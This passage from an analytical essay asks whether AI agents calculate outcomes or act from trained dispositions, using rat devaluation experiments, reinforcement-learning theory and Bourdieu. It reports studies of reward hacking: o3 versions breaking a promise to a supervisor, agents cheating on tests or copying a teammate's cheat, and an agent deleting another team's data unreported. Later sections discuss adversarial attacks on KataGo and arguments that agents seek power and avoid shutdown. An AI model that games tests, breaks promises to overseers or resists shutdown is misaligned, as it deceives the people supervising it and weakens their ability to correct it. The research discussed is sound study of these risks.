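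When the two demands came from people of different social standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, the models deferred to the senior person more reliably than they had deferred to the system message. Leibo's team could claim this as a success, since any network will absorb the norm of deferring to a boss from human text, while software companies invented the system message only recently. Bourdieu could claim it too, because nobody had told the models to obey executives, and the speaker's rank influenced them more than the official order of priority.

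A stated rule can also control conduct while leaving the tendency in place. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had begun to mention goblins frequently. It had rewarded playful language in an optional "nerdy" personality, the reward happened to favour metaphors about small creatures, and the habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. Before it could retrain the model behind its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI added a line to the agent's prompt forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An observer who read only Codex's replies might conclude that the model had no tendency to mention goblins. The observer would have to delete the line to find out whether their absence was due to the rule or the model's disposition. OpenAI published a command that deleted it, for users who wanted the model to mention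 goblins again.

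## Whether networks calculate outcomes or act from trained dispositions

Deleting the line about goblins showed what Codex did without that rule. Outcome devaluation, a test psychologists developed on rats, can check for calculation in a similar way, but it makes an outcome worthless instead of removing a rule.

### Rats, levers and sugar

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. A rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and got the other kind free. Later, with the lever out of reach, they made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

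The lever delivered nothing during this test. If it had still delivered pellets, even a rat acting purely from habit could have learned that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rats could only have pressed less by combining two facts they had learned separately, that the lever gives these pellets and that these pellets make them ill.

Adams then varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less if they were made averse to the pellets, but after 500, the aversion made little difference. Pressing had apparently begun as a means of getting pellets and become a habit with more training.

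Later experiments show that such habits can persist even after animals lose their appetite for the reward. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets ate fewer of them, but pressed the lever as much as healthy controls did while presses produced no pellets. They pressed less than the controls only when presses produced pellets again. The rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* cut their intake of saccharin solution from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres after it made them ill, but still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever.

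Long training doesn't always have this effect. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation while rats working for grain pellets didn't, although both groups pressed at similar rates. With only five rats in each group, this is weak evidence. The effect is even harder to find in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people's behavior more habitual.

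### Three ways to choose a lever

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) explained the rat results with two methods from the theory of reinforcement learning. A model-based agent follows the logic of consequences and works out each action's expected utility afresh every time. A model-free agent keeps only a running estimate $Q(a)$ of how well each action has paid, and corrects it after each reward $r$:

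$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The running estimates become more reliable with practice, which would explain why Adams's rats changed after 500 presses.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig (2019) objected, in "Habits without Values", that a habit needs no estimate of value at all. In their theory, each action has a strength $H$ between 0 and 1, which rises when the animal takes that action and falls when it takes another:

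$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a \text{ taken}] - H(a)\big)$$

The reward does not appear in this formula. It matters only indirectly, because an animal still pursuing a goal will repeat whatever achieves it.

Suppose a left lever gives sucrose worth 10 and a right lever gives grain worth 4. A rat has pressed the left lever many times, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then the sucrose becomes worthless.

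| Method | Score for left, before | Score for left, just after | Score for right | What it takes to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 10 | 0 | 4 | Nothing; the next press is on the right |
| Model-free | 10 | 10 | 4 | Nine presses that bring worthless sucrose, since 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 |
| Habit strength | 1 | 1 | 0 | Seven presses on the right, which something other than habit must cause |

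Leibo and colleagues count both model-based and model-free theories as rational choice, because both have the agent maximize a value. By this definition, a rat that presses left nine more times is still maximizing value, but with outdated estimates. But a model-free agent doesn't predict what might follow from an action, which is one of the four questions in March's logic of consequences, so it doesn't follow that logic in his sense.

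Network training is much like the third method. When a network learns from a demonstration, the update changes each action's score in proportion to $\mathbb{1}[a \text{ demonstrated}] - \pi(a \mid s)$, which is nearly Miller's formula with the policy in place of $H$. Policy-gradient training multiplies this change by the reward, so the reward affects how strong a disposition becomes without being stored in it. If a network were just a table of action scores, it would fail a devaluation test. Large networks can compute much more than a table can, so we have to test them to find out whether they fail too.

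### New values in the prompt

The obvious test is to tell a language model that the sucrose now causes illness. It would almost certainly choose the other lever, but this shows less than it would in a rat. The new value $v$ is part of the model's input, so its policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s, v)$$

and a fixed disposition can respond to $v$ just as it responds to anything else in the text. People in the training text generally avoid food that makes them ill. A network that had learned to avoid whatever a text describes as harmful would pass the test without forecasting anything.

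Harder questions give somewhat better evidence of whether a network calculates outcomes. Suppose the left lever gives 10 units with probability 0.9 and the right lever gives 20 with probability 0.4. A network that picks the biggest number chooses the right lever, while one that calculates the expected values, 9 and 8, chooses the left. A network that answers many such questions correctly has learned more than a crude association, although it could still have learned the common patterns one by one.

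Neuroscientists faced the same problem before language models existed. In their "two-step task", a player chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own place but occasionally leads to the other option's place. After an unusual transition and a win, a simple model-free player repeats its choice, while a model-based player switches because the other option usually leads to the place where it won. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that a player could produce the model-based pattern without planning, by treating a win after an unusual transition as a cue to switch. Jane Wang and colleagues (2018) later found the model-based pattern in a network that they had trained with a model-free method and then tested with fixed weights. Its choices alone weren't enough to tell whether it planned or had a sophisticated habit.

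A further complication is that language models are trained on text about habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) warns that an AI agent may show a pattern of excessive habit simply because such text describes it. The paper therefore gives more weight to a test inside the network, in which researchers silence the pathway from cue to response and check whether sensitivity to outcomes returns.

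Researchers can also change a value without putting it into words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), they pushed a model's activations in a pleasant or unpleasant direction, stopped, and then let the model choose. In the main experiment the visible text stayed the same, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computations differed. Stronger pushes changed the choices more. This resembles the rats' illness more closely than a sentence in a prompt does. But the pushes may have acted like a bad mood, which can change what people choose without their linking any particular action to any particular result.

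### Changing what the grader rewards

A closer match to the rat experiment would change an outcome's value by altering the network's weights, separately from the action that produces the outcome. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wrote thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers about what a "grader", the program that scores a model's work, rewards, and then fine-tuned copies of o3 on them. They left out descriptions of how AI models behave so that the copies would have no example to imitate.

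In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
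|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column, worked out here from the rounded percentages, uses the measure that Højmark and colleagues prefer. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates, it is

$$\Delta = \log \frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log \frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents that rewarded finishing changed little. Nearly all of the difference came from the documents that rewarded honesty. This is very close to devaluation, because the late version mostly stopped breaking the promise once doing so was no longer rewarded, although nobody had trained it on the task.

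The documents include a second authority to avoid a problem that Højmark and colleagues met in early trials. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law favoured a certain programming style. The model inferred that the leadership must want EU law obeyed, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what a grader likes might likewise infer that users like it too. Setting the two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity. Across 14 coding evaluations, which measured harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew during training, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

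Reinforcement learning made o3's behaviour more sensitive to what was rewarded, the opposite of what long training did to Adams's rats. The likely reason is the variety of training tasks. Adams's rats had one lever and one kind of reward to earn, so a fixed response always worked. A language model trains on many tasks with different graders, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that tracking what the grader rewards scores well across all of them. Yutaka Kosaki and Anthony Dickinson similarly reported in 2010 that rats trained with two levers for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training.

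The experiment has weaknesses as a devaluation test. Adams and Dickinson kept the lever away from the rats while they learned to dislike the pellets, but some of the invented documents described tasks blocked by a rule, much like the task with the promise. The copies could have learned a fairly direct association from them. The increase in sensitivity was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations, and none of these versions of o3 had the released model's safety training.

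Even a perfect result would show sensitivity to outcomes without proving that the model calculated them. A clerk who always does what the current manager likes will change his ways when the manager changes, without working out what he stands to gain. The late o3 might similarly be disposed to do what the current grader likes. But the results count strongly against a habit of Hopf's kind, since a model with such a habit would have kept breaking the promise.

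### Plans inside networks

An agent that calculates has to represent something about the future, and researchers have found such representations in several networks. Lindsey's team examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets in the same study that traced how it adds. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit", which shows that the planned word influenced the words leading up to it.

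Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network can choose a move without the program's usual search. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to identify the best move two turns ahead. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe was right 92% of the time. Altering the activations for the square of that later move also harmed the network's choice of its current move far more than altering those for most other squares.

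More evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a Sokoban agent represented, for each square, which way it would later move or push a box there. When they altered these representations, the agent carried out the altered plan. Its plans also improved when it had extra time before moving. The agent was trained with a model-free method, so a network can learn to plan even when its training procedure involves no planning.

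Other studies provide weaker evidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B that indicates whether the model is on the right track. For 25 criteria not used to find the direction, it distinguished text before a criterion was met from text after it, scoring above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. But this is an estimate of progress, and the CoinRun agent also had one, yet ran past the positions its critic valued most. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe for representations of the future performed at chance in development, scoring 0.030 compared with about 0.028 for guessing. The information may have been missing, or the probe may have been a poor way to find it.

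The successful studies show that networks can plan how to reach a goal, but not that a network would choose another goal if the current one lost its value. The Sokoban agent was never told that boxes on targets had become worthless. It had no way to take in that information, so it would presumably have kept pushing boxes as skilfully as before. Such an agent calculates how to reach its goal, but the goal itself is a trained disposition. Adams's rats needed hardly any planning to press a lever, but they were more flexible about their goal and would still stop pressing after 100 presses if the food made them ill.

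### Do language models have utilities?

A maximizer also needs reasonably stable values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for them by asking language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and fitted these numbers so that the model would prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

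$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should prefer the better outcome about 76% of the time. More capable models fitted such a utility function better, and Mazeika's team concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

The good fit shows that the network's stated preferences have a fairly consistent order, unlike the empty sort of utility that one can attribute to a breaking glass or a man of honour. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the utility model has only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so it would fit haphazard preferences badly.

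It is less clear whether the ranking in a model's answers reflects how it values outcomes or a habit of answering. Language models often favour an option because it comes first. Mazeika's team asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove the bias, but it also treats what may be a simple habit as equal utility for the two outcomes.

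Letting a model give a neutral answer can also change its measured preferences. One of the most widely discussed results was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited this comparison and let the model answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. More generally, they found that measured preferences shifted considerably with the format of the question. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no ranking, since a person who is forced to choose may also reveal a preference that he would rather not act on. But a utility that disappears when the question is reworded is a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent.

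Consistent answers could also come from training text. People nearly always prefer a large sum of money to a small one and health to illness, so a network that has learned to continue their writing will acquire much of the same ranking. To show that the ranking guides action, a researcher would have to lower the value of one outcome and see whether the model's behavior changed in the tasks that lead to it.

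### Systematic and random errors

An agent with a stable but wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far language models do so, by giving them the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

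Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake each time, and 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This doesn't seem to be only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

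Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally consistent or less so. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent that has already taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, can't average it with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right point improved faster than their ability to keep moving towards it over many steps.

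These results count against picturing language models as steady maximizers, at least for models more than a year old. They don't show that the consistent part of the error comes from a goal, although Hägele and colleagues describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has a large bias but no objective. A model that answers every altered version of a famous riddle with the original solution is also biased, probably from habit.

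The results also do not extend easily to the coding agent that edits a failing test. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which, as far as they could tell, the training objective matched what people wanted. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve. Rewarding an agent for passing tests that it can alter is an example of such training.

### What cheating rates measure

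The widest recent comparison of such agents is Gray Swan's, which covers 20 models. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

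The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be sampling error, although smaller differences may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Training capable agents doesn't inevitably make them cheat often, since some of the most capable ones cheat least.

They are a poor measure of reward-seeking, however. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This counts as reward hacking in Gray Swan's test, but it could as easily have come from a careless tidying habit, like Gemini's deletion of the test script, as from pursuit of a score.

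An average also conceals how the cheating is distributed. Suppose an agent cheats in scenario $i$ with probability $p_i$. If we score cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, the error in that scenario splits into

$$p_i = p_i^2 + p_i(1 - p_i)$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. An agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs in every scenario has an incoherence of 0.37. Another agent with almost the same average might cheat every time in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine, with an incoherence of 0. The second agent has a definite response to certain situations, and one would want to know what those 16 have in common. The first is closer to tossing a weighted coin.

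Cheating rates vary widely between tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Measured rates also depend on how cheating is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a language model read each run for signs of cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into its tasks so that a program, rather than a language model, can detect when an agent has used one.

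In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view stated in the title. The inference is reasonable if cheating comes from a disposition that carries over to new situations. But an agent that calculated outcomes might cheat on small tasks and behave well on important ones, where it expected closer checks, or do the reverse if it had more at stake. A low rate of misbehaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and sided with users because they thought graders would reward that.

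Learning why an agent cheats requires changing the consequences of cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the instructions. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. In another experiment, agents could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. When the record also included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it.

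The drop from 96% to 68% looks like the behaviour of a half-habitual rat, but a calculating agent might also have kept cheating. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so an agent that cared only about passing had nothing to lose by trying a cheat that might be rejected. Vaid prefers a third explanation, that acceptance works as permission, which is closer to norm-matching. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an internal measure of permission was also higher when the record marked the cheat as accepted (0.49) than when the record had no label (0.35), though the margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

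These explanations would be easier to distinguish if correct code could also pass the task. An agent that calculated outcomes would then have little reason to copy a cheat that an audit had rejected, and an agent that looked for permission would have no reason to. If many agents copied it anyway, habit would be the best remaining explanation.

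## Whether calculation and rule-following are themselves trained dispositions

An agent that calculates whether cheating would be worthwhile has already, in some way, settled on calculating. It could instead have asked what a good programmer would do, or simply made its usual edit. Pouliot thinks that in people, practical sense determines which of these they do, so it comes before the other logics of action. If the same is true of networks, evidence that a network calculates doesn't count against the dispositional model, because its dispositions would have led it to calculate.

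### Pouliot's argument for priority

Pouliot starts from the fact that nobody uses the same logic everywhere. A man who plans his investments by comparing expected returns is being sensible, but his family and friends will think him odd or worse if he spends money on them in the same way. Political leaders also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their military options when they want to deter an enemy, but tend to keep to shared norms in a quarrel with close allies, even when this puts them at some disadvantage. In a passage that Lu and colleagues quote in their roundtable on his book, Pouliot writes that agents "feel whether a given social context calls for" one logic or another.

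His next premise is that this feeling doesn't come from calculating or applying a rule. People learn the difference between a bank and a family dinner by taking part in both. Pouliot adds that someone who follows an unofficial convention can often state it but will find it harder to explain why it applies to the case at hand. In Lu's example, a mourner may consider whether a black outfit is appropriate for a funeral without ever considering whether to go. Pouliot concludes that practical sense is "ontologically prior" to the other logics because it determines which of them a person uses.

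The first premise is hard to deny, and a regress like Wittgenstein's can support the second. If people had to calculate whether to calculate, they would first have to calculate whether that was worth doing, and so on without end. Something other than calculation must therefore start the process. But it needn't be know-how, since a conventional chess engine starts searching only because a programmer programmed it to.

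People also sometimes choose a logic deliberately. An engaged couple may discuss whether to treat their marriage partly as a contract, and a hospital may debate whether to ration an expensive drug by cost-effectiveness. Niilo Kauppi similarly objected that diplomats, unlike tennis players, have time to reflect. Pouliot replied to critics in 2017 that negotiators' calculations also depend on ways of doing things that nobody discusses.

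That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim. The hospital's managers need a tacit command of language to debate anything, but that doesn't mean tacit know-how determined their decision. In the roundtable, Ole Jacob Sending makes the related objection that Pouliot justified studying the NATO-Russia Council partly by assuming that practical knowledge comes first, which a doubtful reader would want the study to show. Pouliot answers that he never meant that practical knowledge matters more than reflection, only that it makes reflection possible. He thereby defends the weaker claim but offers little support for the stronger one, that practical sense selects the logic.

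Kornprobst (2011), in *The agent's logics of action*, doubts that there are separate logics to select. He thinks scholars have imposed these categories on people who are making judgements by bringing particular cases under general ideas. His example is Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, during the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask which logic comes first, at least for people.

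### Expected value as a learned routine

Leibo and colleagues give the stronger claim a computational form. In their theory, an actor who calculates is running through a learned series of questions much like March's, and norm-matching is another such series. The actor also learns which series to use, and selects it by pattern completion, as if answering the question "What decision logic should Alice follow?" If $\ell$ stands for a logic, one can split the policy into two parts:

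$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\ell} \pi(\ell \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s, \ell)$$

The first factor is the probability of using a given logic in situation $s$, and the second is the probability of an action once that logic is in use. Pouliot's stronger claim is about the first factor. A network can calculate perfectly even when training alone determines that it uses calculation in $s$.

Leibo and colleagues regard calculation as a norm of certain communities. Journals reject economists who violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. They also warn against inferring calculation from good results. Hadza hunters make bows that supply most of the meat in their diet. Yet researchers found that expert bow makers didn't know about some of the design's trade-offs, and most participants gave reasons like "it is the Hadza way".

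This is convincing for cost-benefit analysis, which people learn from teachers and colleagues, but much less so for calculation in general. Adams's rats could pass a devaluation test even though other rats had not taught them to consider consequences, and people presumably share some of this untaught ability. A language model's ability to calculate can only come from training, so the claim that calculation is a trained disposition is safer for networks than for the people Pouliot describes.

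Calling lengthy reasoning a norm is riskier, because many current models learned it from numerical rewards, which Leibo and colleagues don't count as social sanctions.

### When reasoning models stop to think

Leibo and colleagues use a well-known puzzle to explain deliberation. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The quick answer is 10 cents. A longer answer writes out the equations,

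$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10,$$

and arrives at 5 cents. In their theory the same network produces both, and deliberating just means generating a longer text before answering. The network does this when several answers compete and it has learned to resolve such conflicts by writing more. They add that more thought can also make an answer worse, as when people who are good with numbers use their skill to explain away statistics that offend their politics.

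The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a network can learn this habit from reward alone. It trained its R1-Zero model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers and a required format, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

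Models trained in this way also deliberated over questions that didn't need it. In 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model for the sum of 2 and 3, and it produced 13 solutions in one response. Like the man who works out the cost of his mother's birthday present, it was using a routine that had worked elsewhere. It isn't clear that this was irrational, though, since training that rewards only the answer gives a network no incentive to be brief.

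Suppose a developer does charge for length. If a network answers correctly with probability $p_0(s)$ at once and $p_1(s)$ after thinking, and thinking costs $c$, then thinking is worthwhile when

$$p_1(s) - p_0(s) > c$$

If thinking is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05, a model should think about a problem where it raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, but not about 2 + 3. In 2025 Jiajie Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to choose between thinking and answering at once. One small model's responses became 53% shorter on average and slightly more accurate. The model chose at the start of its response, before writing any reasoning that could have compared the two options. This choice is the closest thing in a network to Pouliot's feeling for what a situation requires. It could still come from a rapid internal estimate of the chances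 of success without and with thinking, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which the experiment wasn't designed to detect.

In other systems the network doesn't make this choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a separate router to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and many products let the user set how long a model thinks. A network may also calculate before giving an immediate answer, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. We therefore know mostly about when models deliberate in writing.

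### Does "in X, Y follows" describe everything?

If calculation counts as a disposition whenever it occurs, it is hard to see what could refute the dispositional model. "In situation X, Y follows" can describe a diplomat, a chess engine or a falling stone. Describing every disposition as maximizing some utility is equally uninformative. To be useful, the dispositional model needs to predict how the agent produces its actions, what mistakes it makes, and what it does in unfamiliar situations.

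Two chess programs can make the same move in every ordinary endgame even though one searches through possible continuations and the other looks up its move in a stored table. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, the searching program would play for stalemate once someone entered the new rule, while the other would keep making its old moves until someone recomputed the table. Extra time may also help the first program, but not the second.

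Many strong game-playing programs combine search with trained judgement. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, searches many moves ahead but uses a trained network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. This opponent beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the opponent. It won by getting KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, and KataGo didn't detect that the group was in danger until too late. More search helped but didn't remove the weakness, because the search relied on the network's judgement of these positions.

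KataGo helps make Pouliot's weaker claim concrete. Its calculations depend on trained judgement, and they go wrong in positions that training covered poorly. A language model that reasons step by step should have similar weaknesses if its reasoning is also a trained routine. It should overlook options that rarely came up in training and sometimes deliberate when the cues are familiar but there is nothing to gain. The 13 solutions to 2 + 3 fit the prediction about needless deliberation. A network that calculated equally well in all situations, and only when the benefit justified the extra computation, would be evidence against the habitus model.

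### Does it matter where calculation comes from?

A critic could accept all this and still find it irrelevant. A chess opponent that calculates well is just as hard to beat whether it was trained or programmed to calculate. If training gives a network a reliable disposition to list its options, forecast their results and take the best, then the network is a maximizer for practical purposes.

The objection is correct wherever the routine runs reliably, so the practical question is how reliable it is. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 98% chance of continuing to calculate towards the same goal. If a single lapse ruins the plan, it succeeds about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real agent may notice a lapse and return to its plan. But they suggest that the difference between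 a trained calculator and a true maximizer could be large in one generation of models and small in the next.

Even a system that calculates reliably gets some things from its training, including which options it considers and what counts as a good result. These are easy to ignore when predicting its next move in a familiar task, but they matter more when predicting what it will do with new powers, which is the subject of many arguments about AI risk.

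### Would a trained agent seek power?

Many of these arguments assume a maximizer. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to keep running and acquire resources, since both would help them achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later combined this with his "orthogonality thesis", the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Together, these claims imply that an AI could be very capable, want something worthless, and seek power to get it.

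A simple case shows why the argument is plausible. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among $n$ others. If its utilities for all $n + 1$ outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so

$$P(\text{keep running}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine other outcomes, 90% of such agents would avoid shutdown. Alex Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021.

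Training doesn't choose utility functions at random, however, and a network with trained dispositions doesn't have to consider every outcome it could reach. Under the dispositional model, we predict its behavior by asking what training strengthened and how far that carries over, rather than what would help with most goals. A coding agent that has only fixed functions may have no tendency to prevent its own shutdown, even if staying on would let it fix more of them.

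In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a decision procedure can tend to seek power without maximizing anything. Roughly, it is enough that changing the procedure's settings can redirect it towards many different outcomes. A language model that pursues whatever goal its prompt contains, by whatever means work, comes close to meeting this condition.

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen power-seeking directly. If extra permissions, money or computing time helped an agent in many training tasks, it may learn to acquire them even when it has no further goal that requires them. Langosco's agent did something similar on a small scale when it collected surplus keys, which a maximizer would not have done. So a dispositional agent might seek less power than Omohundro feared in some situations and more than it could use in others. Unlike with a maximizer, developers would need to vary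 what training rewards, and changing the payoffs the agent expects might have little effect.

### Practices instead of goals

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. He thinks people act rationally by taking part in practices, a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice, such as mathematics or friendship, combines actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging what people do, and it sustains and develops itself. Grietzer's formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly", so someone devoted to honesty, for example, promotes it by honest means.

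Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics of one sort tends to lead to good mathematics of other sorts. So if a mathematician wants her field to flourish, usually no mathematical work will help more than excellent mathematics. Grietzer thinks every viable practice needs this property. He allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire who will give $100 billion to research if a leading mathematician does some long division.

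For qualities like honesty, which apply to everything an agent does, he sketches a decision rule. If $x(a)$ is the honesty of an act and $X$ is the total honesty of the agent's later acts, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Big[ f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big) \Big]$$

where both functions have an upper limit and the limit on $g$ is lower. Suppose $f$ can reach 10 and $g$ only 3. A frank answer scores 9 + 1 = 10. A lie that guarantees a lifetime of honesty scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent won't tell it, although an agent that maximized total honesty would. A slightly evasive answer with the same benefit scores 8 + 3 = 11, and the agent accepts that.

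Grietzer applies this to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. An AI with the goal of being as corrigible as possible over its lifetime might resist anyone who tried to make it less corrigible. An AI that practised corrigibility wouldn't, because resisting them would itself be a failure of corrigibility.

The rule still maximizes something, and Grietzer concedes that one can rewrite any policy as a utility function. He therefore defines a consequentialist more narrowly, as an agent that would value a course of events about equally whether or not it included the agent's own present act. The honest agent doesn't fit this definition, because it cares whether it is itself lying now. The narrower definition gives "maximizer" some content, which the triviality objection showed it needs.

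Grietzer doesn't mention Bourdieu, and their accounts differ in substance as well as vocabulary. Bourdieu describes how people act, which is mostly without reflection, while Grietzer recommends a way of deliberating. People in Bourdieu's fields also compete, partly for the right to define excellence. Mathematicians, for instance, compete for chairs and prizes as well as proving theorems. In Bourdieu's account, people can accumulate power without aiming for it, so organising an AI around a practice wouldn't by itself stop it from seeking power.

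Grietzer sees part of this problem. He asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers, or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks practices have natural boundaries that would exclude the last of these, but he finds the boundaries hard to draw. Support work is a harder case, since an AI therapist devoted to one couple might harm everyone else for their sake. He answers that an agent should also practise general virtues such as kindness and honesty, but its safety then depends mostly on those virtues.

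A commenter on Grietzer's essay at The Gradient suggested that if machines optimize by nature, the formula reduces to "optimize optimization optimally", and complained that Grietzer imposes human virtues on machines from outside. The first objection assumes that networks have a nature apart from their training, and there is little evidence for that. The second is true, but any upbringing, including a child's, also imposes virtues from outside.

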